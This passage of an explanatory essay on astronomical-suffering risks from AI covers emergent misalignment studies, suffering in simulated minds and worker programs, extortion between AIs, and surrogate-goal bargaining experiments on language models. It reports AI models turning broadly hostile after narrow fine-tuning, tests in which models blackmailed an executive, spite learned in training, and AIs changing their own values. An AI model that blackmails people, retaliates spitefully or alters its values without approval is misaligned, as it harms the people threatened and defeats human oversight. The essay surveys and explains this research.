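Yudkowsky read it this way when the result came out in 2025. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a survey of reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as suggesting that the model has "a central good-evil discriminator and you just retrained it to be evil". He thought this was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If writing secure code and being kind to users are linked inside a model, training it to do one good thing may help with the others, and developers may get more use out of AIs before they become dangerous. But he also saw a risk that an AI trained not to improve itself might break that one rule under pressure and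 then turn bad in general, "like a rebellious teenager". This resembles the problem with V, since the closer a model comes to having a single representation of goodness, the easier it may be to reverse everything at once.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the training inverts the model's previous persona, selects the most obvious persona that fits the new examples, or does something else. Mowshowitz doubted it was an inversion, because many of the model's evil answers were things nobody had needed to train it not to say, and its neutral habits, such as acting as an assistant, did not seem to reverse. He thought the model had become "antinormative", doing whatever looks wrong because it looks wrong. It also didn't act strategically. An AI trying to minimize V would have good reason to hide its intentions, but these models announced that they wanted to enslave humanity.

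Later experiments partly support the idea of a single reversible direction. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who helped discover the effect, describes a "knob" that can turn a model's evil up or down. But there seems to be more than one such direction. Li and colleagues compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data, using a scale on which 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. The average similarity was 0.77 between bad medical advice and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between bad medical advice and insecure code. When they rewrote the same bad medical advice as code, the similarity to the original was still only 0.46. If narrow training simply flipped one internal sign, all of these figures should be close to 1.

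The models' descriptions of themselves don't fit a clean reversal either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained the same model on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that behaved badly, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. A malicious model might lie about being aligned, but the same kind of training also produced models that said they were misaligned.

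Some of the effect may be damage to the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training partly wears down a model's ability to keep characters distinct and stay in character. If so, emergent misalignment partly resembles the gibberish that a sign error usually produces. An emergently misaligned model often gives both a good answer and a cruel one to the same question, unlike the reversed GPT-2, which wrote only explicit text.

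That inconsistency could make the problem harder to spot in testing than GPT-2's was, because a tester might see only the good answers. Looking inside the network may help. Wang and colleagues found that activity in their "toxic persona" feature could sometimes show that a training procedure was making a model misaligned before the model's answers did.

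## Suffering as a by-product of useful computation

A reversed AI would fill its computers with suffering minds because suffering was its goal. An AI with an indifferent goal, such as making paperclips, might also run minds that suffer, if they helped it make predictions or did useful work. It would not aim for fates worse than death, but its goal would not rule out causing them while solving the many problems involved in making paperclips.

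Baumann calls this an incidental s-risk because, as on a factory farm, nobody is trying to cause the suffering. In an agential s-risk, an agent actively wants to cause harm, for example out of sadism, hatred or revenge. His third category, natural s-risks, covers suffering on that scale with no powerful agent behind it, such as the suffering of wild animals on many planets. The categories don't match indifference and malice exactly, because Baumann counts threats made during a war as agential, and an indifferent AI could make those too.

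The distinction is useful because a more efficient method can end incidental suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an argument by West that people are "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells became cheaper than factory farming, the same laziness would lead people to abandon factory farming. An indifferent AI would switch to a painless method as soon as it was slightly more efficient, while a malicious AI would switch only if it valued the gain in efficiency more than the suffering it would give up.

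### Simulated people

Suppose an AI needs to predict how people will react if it cuts off their electricity. It builds a model of a person and simulates the power cut. A model that works more like a real brain may predict better, and at some level of detail it might be conscious. The AI runs the model through thousands of power cuts, records its reactions and deletes it. Bostrom calls moral harm inside an AI's own computation "mind crime".

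An AI might run conscious models of people for mundane reasons. Arbital's *Mindcrime* points out that even reading the directions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant. There could be more models than living people, because an AI could consider many possible versions of each person. It could also run conscious models of itself, or of successors it was thinking of building, and erase them after comparing them.

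An AI that had killed everyone would have less reason to predict people, but it might want to know about other civilisations. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it could simulate the history of life on Earth to help locate the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever usually stops lifeless matter from developing into a civilisation that others could see. This would help the AI judge whether it was likely to meet rivals. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) imagines an AI simulating evolution on many kinds of planet for this purpose. Most wild animals die a painful death soon after birth, and an accurate simulation would include them. Tomasik also considers an AI at war, which could plan real battles the way game-playing programs often choose moves, by playing out many possible continuations. It could simulate the soldiers in enough detail to get the outcome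 right.

### Workers in pain

An AI with a large project would probably divide the work among smaller programs and robots. If some of these could suffer, they would be what Tomasik calls "suffering subroutines". Sotala and Gloor reason that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way to do so, since evolution arrived at it. An AI might therefore build workers that feel pain if such workers performed best. Humans have some empathy for each other because it helped their ancestors, but an AI with no equals to deal with might have no use for it.

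The workers might also feel less happiness than people do. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running from danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills, friendships and other resources for later. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed, and wanted to stay in charge of them, would have little reason to let them build resources of their own, so it might keep the negative emotions and leave out the positive ones.

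A friendlier AI could make the same choice. If developers taught it to care only about humans, it might ignore pain in anything that was not human enough. In U = G + cW, c would be positive, but W would leave out nearly all existing minds. Sotala and Gloor also describe an AI that counts all suffering as bad but is in a hurry to colonise space. By one of Bostrom's estimates, each second of delay in doing so loses 10^14 potential lives. An AI that took this literally might send out robots that suffer, because designing painless ones would take too long.

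### A billionth of a planet-sized computer

The numbers could be very large. Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) cites a rough estimate of 10^42 operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match the human brain's abilities, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10%.

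Suppose an AI has one such computer and spends a billionth of it, or 10^33 operations a second, on simulating people. At 10^15 operations a second each, it can run 10^18 people at once, more than 100 million for every person now alive. If they live for 80 years at normal speed, that comes to about 12 million billion lives a year. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humanity would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, which this billionth of the computer could perform in between one second and 17 minutes.

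The table assumes that one simulated person in a thousand is in agony at any moment, if such people can feel anything. It multiplies the number in agony by the chance that they are conscious, first using Carlsmith's central figure for a brain and then his very high one.

| Chance that the simulations are conscious | Expected number in agony (10^15 operations per mind) | Expected number in agony (10^21 operations per mind) |
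|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 trillion | 500 million |
| 1% | 10 trillion | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 billion | 1,000 |

These figures are averages. Minds built to the same design are probably either all conscious or all unconscious, so the middle row describes a 99% chance that nobody suffers and a 1% chance that the suffering is a hundred times the figure shown.

The billionth and the thousandth are made up, and both could easily be zero. Carlsmith was also estimating the computing power needed to do a brain's tasks, which may differ from the amount needed to feel pain. But the example suggests that a shortage of computing power would not prevent this kind of suffering. Whether it happens depends on three much less certain premises: that digital minds can suffer, that detailed simulation is better than prediction methods that need less computing power, and that efficient designs retain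 suffering.

### Can a digital mind suffer?

Bostrom assumes that consciousness depends on the structure of a computation, not on what the computer is made of. He needs only a modest version of this assumption, that copying a brain's processes down to the individual synapse would be enough to produce experience, and he describes that version as quite widely accepted. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue will reject even the modest version and conclude that the computer in the example produces no suffering, however large it is.

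In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) gives about a 60% chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible, provided that nothing halts technological progress over the next century. Even if they do, he isn't certain that anyone would run them on a large scale. He gives about a 15% chance that AIs will take control and choose not to.

Conscious minds might not suffer, either. Suffering may require something quite specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, in which case an AI would be less likely to create it by accident. But if very simple programs can suffer, an AI that took no care to avoid causing suffering could create huge numbers of them. Sotala and Gloor treat what suffering requires as a major open question.

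### Would an AI need to simulate anyone?

Arbital's entry itself raises the objection that an AI clever enough to build a detailed model of a human mind might be too clever to use it in this way. A program can often calculate over many possibilities at once, just as a pollster can estimate how a city will vote without imagining each voter's day. Language models already predict much of what people write, even though nobody built them by copying a brain synapse by synapse.

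Arbital replies that a model may not have to be a faithful copy of anyone to be conscious, because an efficient shortcut could still contain enough of the computation that goes on in a person. Saad adds that even a superintelligent AI will have limited computing power, so it will need to approximate answers to problems it can't solve exactly, such as how a society will develop, and simulations are often a good way to do this. But limited computing power is also a reason to keep the simulations crude. An AI forecasting a famine might need to simulate how much farmers ate and where they went, but not what hunger felt like. So this premise looks weaker for predicting crowds than for predicting one important person in an unfamiliar situation, where the details of that person's thinking might decide the outcome.

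### Would efficient workers feel pain?

Evolution's use of pain is weak evidence about what an AI would do. Evolution had to work with nerve cells and small changes to existing animals, while an AI could design a worker from scratch. The philosopher David Pearce has argued for minds that run on "gradients of bliss". Burning a hand would make someone with such a mind less happy but not unhappy, and the drop would be enough to make them pull the hand away. Arbital also expresses doubt that the most efficient subprograms would have anything like pleasure and pain. They might be conscious, and die in large numbers as the AI replaced them, but not suffer.

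Baumann's evidence on the other side is that learning might be more efficient with negative reward signals. But a negative reward is not obviously painful. If a developer adds 10 to every reward in a task of fixed length, a score of −5 becomes 5 and the best way to behave stays the same. Either the workers' feelings don't depend on the sign of the number, or an AI could make them happier while giving up almost nothing. In the second case, an AI that cared even slightly about the workers would make the rewards positive, but an indifferent one would have no reason to.

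Competition might push designs the other way. In a passage that Sotala and Gloor quote, Bostrom imagines digital minds who work at full effort for 49 years, with no break before they die. He doesn't call this inevitable, but we can't be sure that happy minds are always the most productive. Hanson expects digital workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor object that his argument depends on what is profitable also happening to be good for the workers. Nobody has direct evidence about the minds an AI would design, and guesses about this premise probably deserve less confidence than guesses about the other two.

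### Could an AI avoid mind crime?

In the discussion under Arbital's entry, Christiano argued that a sophisticated AI could have preferences about its own thinking. It would soon realise that people would object to a literal simulation of a person, and it could avoid doubtful cases or ask about them. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might have to simulate people in detail to find out which computations they would object to, and so do what it was trying to avoid. He had earlier proposed looking for a "nonperson predicate", a test that labels a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test would have to clear enough useful programs for an AI to do its work, without ever labelling a person "definitely not a person".

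Christiano's solution seems more plausible for an AI that wants to behave well, since such an AI needs only to avoid the likely cases of mind crime. The solution does not address an indifferent AI. Christiano said that an AI able to recognise mind crime but unmotivated to avoid it would be catastrophic for other reasons.

### By-products compared with deliberate torment

An AI that used suffering minds as tools would cause much less suffering per operation than one that aimed at suffering and used all its resources to make its victims' lives worse. The first AI's goal would be an answer or a finished job, so any operation that added to the pain without helping to reach that goal would be a waste.

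In the example, an indifferent AI had 10^15 people in agony. A reversed AI that used the same computer entirely for torment could have 10^27, a trillion times as many. The gap would shrink if suffering workers did most of the indifferent AI's thinking. If they took up a tenth of the machine and one in a thousand was in agony, the reversed AI would cause only 10,000 times as much suffering. Researchers can name many goals for which simulations and workers would be useful, but few ways an AI could come to want suffering, so by-products could still account for more of the expected suffering. But this depends on how unlikely the reversed AI is, and on all three premises.

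Suffering that arises as a by-product can exceed suffering inflicted deliberately on a small scale. AM's five victims endure 545 years of torment between them. The indifferent AI in the example would, without any ill will, exceed that total in less than a ten-thousandth of a second if the people it simulates were conscious.

On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik doubts that an AI that misses human values completely is always safer than one that nearly matches them. An AI with mostly human values might at least avoid causing the worst kinds of agony, such as being eaten alive. A paperclip maximizer would have "no intrinsic inhibitions" against simulating people and animals in unbearable pain if the computation was useful. Tomasik also expects it to do science, possibly including experiments on creatures that can feel, and to need a great many intelligent robots to run its factories and mines. But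 an AI that nearly shared human values might misunderstand what makes a mind conscious and create far fewer minds that could suffer. He has no firm opinion on which kind of AI would cause more suffering in total.

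## Threats aimed at what the victim most disvalues

Unlike simulating suffering minds to improve a forecast, a threat works only if somebody else knows about it and cares. An AI that gives no weight to suffering might therefore commit to causing a great deal of it, because another agent would give up something valuable to prevent it. The earlier example of the power-station engineers and the tests where models blackmailed an executive involved one victim or a small group. Researchers who study s-risks worry more about threats between powerful AIs, because the threatener could harm enormous numbers of minds and the target might care about all of them.

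### What counts as a threat

A threat here means a commitment to harm a target unless it gives way, where carrying out the harm does not in itself benefit the threatener. The economist Thomas Schelling stressed this last condition in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A landlord who says he will evict a tenant because a richer one is waiting is only giving a warning. If he says he will burn the building down unless the tenant pays more, he is making a threat, because he would lose the building too.

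*extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states the conditions more formally. The threatener must do best if the target gives in, and giving in must leave the target worse off than if the threatener had left it alone. Carrying out the threat must also be worse for the threatener than backing down or never making it. Suppose giving in would transfer 10 units from the target to the threatener, and carrying out the threat would use up 2 units of the threatener's resources and do D units of harm to the target.

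| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target gives way | +10 | −10 |
| The target refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −2 | −D |

Once the target has refused, the threatener does better to back down. A target that expects this will refuse, so the threatener has to persuade it that the threat will be carried out. In a 1959 lecture, printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the strategist Daniel Ellsberg described four ways to do this. A threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg gave Hitler as an example of the last, adding that he really was irrational. An AI might find the first technique easier than a person does, because it could hand the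 decision to a simpler program that it cannot stop.

In a 1953 model of bargaining, the mathematician John Nash assumed that each side first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if the talks fail. If the two sides agree, they share equally what they gain by agreeing. Suppose two AIs have 100 units to divide. Without threats, they get 50 each. Now suppose one of them can threaten an action that would make it lose 5 units and the other lose 25. An agreement is then worth 130 units more to them in total than failure, so each gains 65 over what it would have if the talks failed. The threatener ends up with 60 units and the other with 40. If the action would hurt both equally, they would still get 50 each.

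Nobody carries out a threat in Nash's model, because both sides know everything and always agree. The threatener gains only if its threat would hurt the other side more than itself. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) argues that a threat can be believable without meeting this condition, though people often assume otherwise. A government may well believe that an enemy will do something ruinous to both countries if the enemy has left itself no way out.

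### Compassion makes a better target

Let q be the probability the target assigns to the threatener carrying out the threat if the target refuses, and let D be the target's loss if that happens. Refusing has an expected loss of qD, while giving way has a certain loss of 10 units, so the target gives way if qD is greater than 10. If D is 5, no threat works, because even a target certain of the harm prefers it to giving way. If D is 1,000, the target gives way if q is above 1%.

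The size of D depends on what the target values. If an AI's utility is U = G + cW, where c is the weight it gives to people's welfare, then harm to people lowers U in proportion to c. If the threatener lowered people's welfare by 1,000 units without affecting the target's own project, U would fall by 1,000c.

| Target's weight c | Harm to the target (D) | Belief needed for it to give way |
|---|---|---|
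| 0 | 0 | no threat works |
| 0.005 | 5 | no threat works |
| 0.02 | 20 | above 50% |
| 1 | 1,000 | above 1% |

The more an AI cares about people, the easier it is to extort by threatening them. Someone extorting a paperclip maximizer would do better to threaten to melt its paperclips, which would not make anybody suffer. Against an AI that fully shares human values, the most effective threat is whatever humans would find worst. Yudkowsky gave this as a second reason for not putting a complete account of human values, V, into an early AI. If the AI is not immune to extortion, an extorter can use V to identify which outcome to threaten.

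Caring only slightly does not fully protect an AI. If the threatener raised the harm from 1,000 units to 10,000, D would be 50 for the AI with c = 0.005, and a belief above 20% would be enough. If digital minds can suffer, a threatener with a large computer could increase the number of victims fairly easily. But people tend to doubt extravagant threats, and an AI may too, so q could fall as D rises.

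These threats also require at least two powerful parties, one of which cares about the potential victims. A single AI that had already taken over, with no rivals left on or within reach of Earth, would have nobody to extort. The danger posed by simulated minds is different, because an AI could find them useful even if it were alone.

### Why anyone carries out a threat

With D at 1,000, both sides would be better off if the target gave way than if the threatener carried out the threat. The target would lose 10 units instead of 1,000, and the threatener would gain 10 instead of losing 2. Economists and political scientists have long asked why rational parties fight when they could reach a settlement that leaves both better off. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, has asked the same about AIs since at least 2020, when Jesse Clifton wrote its agenda *Cooperation,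 Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Two years later, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* listed the main answers, building on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war.

One reason threats get carried out is private information, meaning facts about a party's strength or resolve that the other side cannot check. Suppose a threatener has bound itself to carry out its threats but can't prove it. It threatens 100 targets, each of which would lose 1,000 units if the threat were carried out (D = 1,000). Twenty of them think the chance of that is above 1% and give way. The other 80 are almost sure the threatener is bluffing, and refuse. The threatener gains 200 units from the first group and loses 160 carrying out its threats against the second, so it gains 40 units overall even though four in five of its threats fail. The targets that refused lose 80,000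 units in total.

If the threatener could prove its commitment, all 100 targets would give way and nobody would be harmed. Clifton suggests that advanced AIs may be much better than humans at proving such things, for instance by making copies of themselves for the other side to inspect. But an AI may have a weakness that it needs to hide, and its willingness to fight may depend on too many things for anyone to summarise. Early AIs might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other's workings.

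Two parties can also fail by committing themselves without knowing what the other has done, which better proof would not prevent. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately check on the other, both may commit before discovering that their demands add up to 120%. Each could instead promise to lower its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But an AI known to back down invites others to demand more, so it may prefer a commitment without exceptions. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could even increase the total harm by encouraging more agents to make threats.

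Reputation gives the threatener a further reason to carry out its threat. If it backs down, it avoids losing 2 units but shows observers that it bluffs. If carrying out the threat persuades just one later target to hand over 10 units, the threatener gains more than it loses. It would then be harming its victims mainly to influence later targets. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* argues that extortion is especially hard to resist when one extorter faces many potential victims.

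### Spite that makes threats believable

A threat is more credible if the threatener would enjoy carrying it out or want to do so for its own sake. Human vengefulness may have evolved partly for this reason, and Shulman suggests that an AI could use the same effect by giving itself a visible desire for retribution. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue more generally in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI might change what it wants to become better at making or resisting threats.

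However, too much malice makes threats less effective. The rule qD > 10 holds only if giving in ends the danger. If r is the probability that the threatener will do the harm even after the target has given in, the target should give in only if (q − r)D is greater than 10. An AI whose own c is −0.003 gains 3 units from lowering people's welfare by 1,000 units and uses up only 2, so it will torment them whether or not the target gives in. Then q and r are both 1, and the target gains nothing by giving in. AM, the computer in Ellison's story, would be a poor extorter because nobody could trust it to stop. A successful extorter must want to do harm only if the target refuses, which is closer to revenge than to AM's hatred of a whole species.

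Macé and colleagues worry that competitive training could produce spiteful preferences without anyone intending it, because rivals give in to a spiteful AI. Spite could also benefit an AI more directly. If developers keep only the agent with the highest score, an agent that gives up 2 points to reduce its closest rival's score by 10 improves its chance of winning. An AI could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when retaliating does them no good.

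An AI could learn extreme punishments without ever carrying one out in training. If every agent adopts the rule "cooperate, but punish any betrayal forever", and none betrays another, no agent ever has to punish. Training then cannot correct the rule's severity, and the AI may take the rule into the outside world, where somebody does eventually betray it. Macé and colleagues mention a review of human revenge which found that people seem not to be thinking of deterrence when they retaliate, and sometimes retaliate in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

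They propose some fairly easy precautions, such as scoring agents on their absolute performance, removing games in which one side can win only if the other loses, and filtering out examples of pointless retaliation. The main drawback is that an AI known to be less spiteful may get worse deals from its rivals. They expect this effect to be small, because rivals often won't know what developers changed or will already have settled on their own commitments. They are not confident that developers could shape the preferences of an AI whose training had otherwise gone wrong. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, its experimental researchers recently narrowed their work on language-model personas to malevolent ones.

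### Refusing every threat

A threat can't succeed against a target that everyone knows will never give way. The threatener can only lose 2 units by carrying it out or lose face by backing down. Some people conclude that very capable agents would never threaten each other, because a capable target would see the advantage of always refusing and a capable threatener would foresee this.

This argument depends on which side commits first. A threatener can commit to making threats and carrying them out however firmly the target has promised to refuse. If the target learns of this before committing, it does better to give in. If neither can see the other's choice, both may commit, and the threatener then carries out the threat. One commenter on *the game theory of blackmail*, a LessWrong post, argued that reliable means of commitment make the two choices simultaneous. Neither party can work out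 what the other has already done through intelligence alone. Refusal is safer if the target has a long record of it, or if the threatener can inspect the target's policy before deciding anything.

A refusal policy must also distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining. A shopkeeper who says "pay the full price or leave" is refusing to trade, not extorting the customer. Suppose instead that two AIs want the same asteroid, and one says that unless it gets 70% it will start mining without coordination and ruin half the ore. Whether this is extortion depends on what would have happened if they had never spoken, and that question may have no good answer. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has payoffs equivalent to those of bargaining over gains from trade, since in both cases the parties negotiate terms for avoiding an outcome that is worse for both. An AI that treated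 every hard bargain as a threat would reject many deals it should accept, but if it treated too few as threats, it would be easy to exploit.

Refusing by mistake does great harm when the target cares a lot about what is threatened. With D = 1,000, one threat carried out does as much harm as giving in 100 times. Refusing is therefore better than always giving in only if fewer than one in 100 of the threats the target would otherwise face are still made and carried out. Giving in encourages more threats, though, which strengthens the case for refusing. The case is also stronger for a target that deals with many potential extorters, like a government that doesn't negotiate with terrorists, because each refusal helps to discourage the others. It is weaker against an extorter that is vengeful, badly informed or keen to impress an audience.

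Refusal policies would probably make threats between capable AIs much rarer. But they could make the remaining threats more dangerous, because a target that has committed to refusing can no longer avoid the threatened harm by giving in.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra thing that an AI is made to disvalue so that people who threaten it will target that thing instead of what the AI's owners care about. The AI is as willing to give in to threats as before, but what they threaten is now harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld thought of the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann coined the name a year later. The Center also notes that Yudkowsky independently considered something similar, a decoy term W in the utility function U = V + W.

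*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with a man called Bob, who lets an AI run his business. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless his AI withdraws from the local market. Bob could tell the AI to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Either threat would cost her $100 to carry out, and the AI is as likely as before to give way. If it refuses and she burns the money, Bob's reputation is unharmed.

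In the running example, the target adopts the goal of preventing a certain bonfire, gives the bonfire a D of 1,000, and ensures that lighting it would use up the same 2 units as tormenting people. The target gives in when 1,000q is greater than 10, as before. The table compares this policy with others for the same 100 threats. In the third and fourth rows, the target refuses every threat.

| Target's policy | Times it gives way | Threats carried out | Loss to what it originally valued | Threatener's result |
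|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 20 | 80 | 80,200 | +40 |
| Surrogate goal | 20 | 80 | 200 | +40 |
| Refuse, and the threatener knows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse, but the threatener has already committed | 0 | 100 | 100,000 | −200 |

Refusing gives the target either the best or the worst result in the table, depending on what the threatener knew. The surrogate goal removes nearly all of the damage in both cases where the threatener can respond to it, and leaves the threatener no worse off, so the threatener has no reason to resist it or to hurry to commit first. The target also doesn't have to work out how likely the threat was or whether the demand was fair.

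This works only if the threatener believes that the AI minds the bonfire and prefers threatening the bonfire to threatening people. If the AI minds both harms equally, the threatener has no reason to prefer either. The AI could mind the bonfire slightly more, or it could become less willing to give in to threats against people. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the second approach is risky because an incompetent threatener might never notice the surrogate goal and go on threatening people, and the AI would now be more likely to refuse.

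Surrogate goals suit an indifferent threatener better than a malicious one. An indifferent AI does not care whether it burns money or torments people, provided that both use the same resources and are equally persuasive. If the threatener instead has a c of −0.001, tormenting people is worth 1 unit to it. Carrying out that threat then has a net loss of 1 unit, compared with 2 for burning money, so it will prefer to threaten people. The target could respond by choosing a surrogate goal that takes less than 1 unit to carry out a threat against. DiGiovanni suggests such a discount to compensate threateners who are not quite sure a surrogate goal is genuine, and it might also win over a mildly malicious one. But making threats less wasteful to carry out is likely to attract more of them, and no discount would satisfy a threatener that wanted the suffering badly enough.

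### Burning money in front of a language model

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals, using language models from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios, which they corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

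In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour, because a model that refuses everything or concedes everything already treats real and surrogate threats alike.

They then tried several ways of giving the models a surrogate goal. Simply explaining the idea and telling the model to adopt it worked worst. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on suitable answers worked much better, and so did a procedure with three prompts. In the first, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model uses the second prompt to rewrite that threat as the ordinary threat it stands for, turning the burned money back into rumours. In the third, the model makes a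 decision about the rewritten scenario, with no mention of surrogate goals in the prompt.

The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to any threat, to check whether a model would now make a special effort to save banknotes. The procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning and more than 10% for the simple instruction when the model could not reason before answering. The procedure worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused so many of the rewrites that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

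This is encouraging evidence that developers can get a model to respond to one threat as if it were another. The experiments do not show that a real opponent would switch to the surrogate, since the threats were only text and no one was actually making them. The best method also works by hiding from the model that the threat is harmless to its user. Oesterheld and colleagues left this out of the final prompt because they suspected that a model that knew it would be less willing to give in. A more capable AI would probably work it out, so for the surrogate to work, the AI would have to care about the burning money even though it knew why someone had taught it to.

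### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022 and called it a "safe Pareto improvement". A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe, in their sense, if this holds however the parties would originally have bargained. DiGiovanni's agenda defines this formally. Let p be the list of strategies the agents would have used, and f a rule that turns these into new ones. f is a safe Pareto improvement if every agent does at least as well under f(p) as under p, for every p under consideration. In the running example, f changes what the threatener aims at, and p covers how much it demands and how often the target pays.

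Two AIs can also agree to make failed negotiations less destructive without using surrogate goals. DiGiovanni describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor they will build together. One insists on a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Both could add a clause that applies only if the other side has added it too. Under this clause, they make the same demands as before, but if the talks fail, they compete for control without using doomsday devices. They might also agree to simulate the war and accept the result, though a simulation detailed enough to contain conscious soldiers would bring back the problem of mind crime. Human precedents include single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

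Neither AI has to accept the other's idea of a fair share, so the method is more robust than most proposals for peaceful bargaining, which require the parties to agree on what is fair. But each AI may still have reasons to decline. It may fear that the other will demand more once conflict is less destructive, or that agents that stay out will see its willingness to take part as weakness. The two may also favour different improvements, and then they have to bargain over which one to adopt.

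The running example shows why the first fear is reasonable. Once the target's owners know that refusing a threat leads only to a bonfire, they may be tempted to tell their AI to refuse every time. The threatener would then lose 200 units over 100 surrogate threats, instead of gaining 40, and would have a reason to go back to threatening people. DiGiovanni therefore looks for arrangements under which an AI's demands stay the same whether or not the other side takes part. Adopting the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decisions might help, because the AI would then set its demands while it still cared about the threats it would face.

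*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which every agent would choose to take part in a safe Pareto improvement, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. The result relies on the strong assumptions that agents commit independently, don't expect others to punish them for taking part, and can each check how the others would have behaved in different circumstances. Finding an improvement may also be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives efficient methods for some versions of the problem, but shows that others belong to a class for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

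DiGiovanni thinks AIs capable of causing a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort by researchers, because these improvements benefit everyone. The main worry is that someone will accidentally rule them out first. As a precaution, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal even to prevent something worse. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult a human. The exception would need very careful wording, because an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons might claim that it applied.

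The Center has begun testing whether current models make commitments that would rule out these improvements, and posted a brief first report in 2026. DiGiovanni has used the models as research assistants, and they seemed to reason rather poorly about the subject even when given a lot of background. Better models may avoid these mistakes, but they could face these choices before anyone has checked whether they do.

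## Cruel people with obedient machines

Ellison's AM began as a weapon that took orders. Suppose it had never learned to hate and had gone on obeying the generals who owned it. Any of them could have ordered it to do everything it does to Ted. In the formula U = G + cW, its weight on human welfare, c, would be zero. But G would measure how well it carried out its orders, so if its owner ordered it to make people suffer, their suffering would raise G.

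A ruler or small group might use AI to hunt down and punish enemies. An operator with enough computing power might tell an AI to torment people, or to create and torment digital minds, if such minds can suffer. A vengeful movement might set up AIs to go on punishing the guilty after all its founders had died, whether or not anyone alive still wanted it.

### Dark traits

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others and care little about morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous and impulsive and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy other people's pain. Althaus and Baumann had in mind people like Stalin, who gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered the victims' families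 to watch. After a failed attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film again and again.

Of these traits, only sadism comes close to malice as defined here. A schemer or a psychopath may just be indifferent to other people's welfare. But the traits tend to occur together. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017) found this for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and some psychologists think a single underlying tendency, the Dark Factor, explains the overlap.

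Estimates of how common these traits are vary with the test. *What is malevolence?* cites an analysis of 11,497 adults that put psychopathy at 4.5% of the general population, but at only 1.2% on a checklist that gives more weight to criminal behaviour. It gives figures of 1.9% and 6.2% for narcissistic personality disorder. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered a questionnaire on the Dark Factor, and nearly 17% of them agreed that they wanted certain people to suffer, even if it meant joining them in hell.

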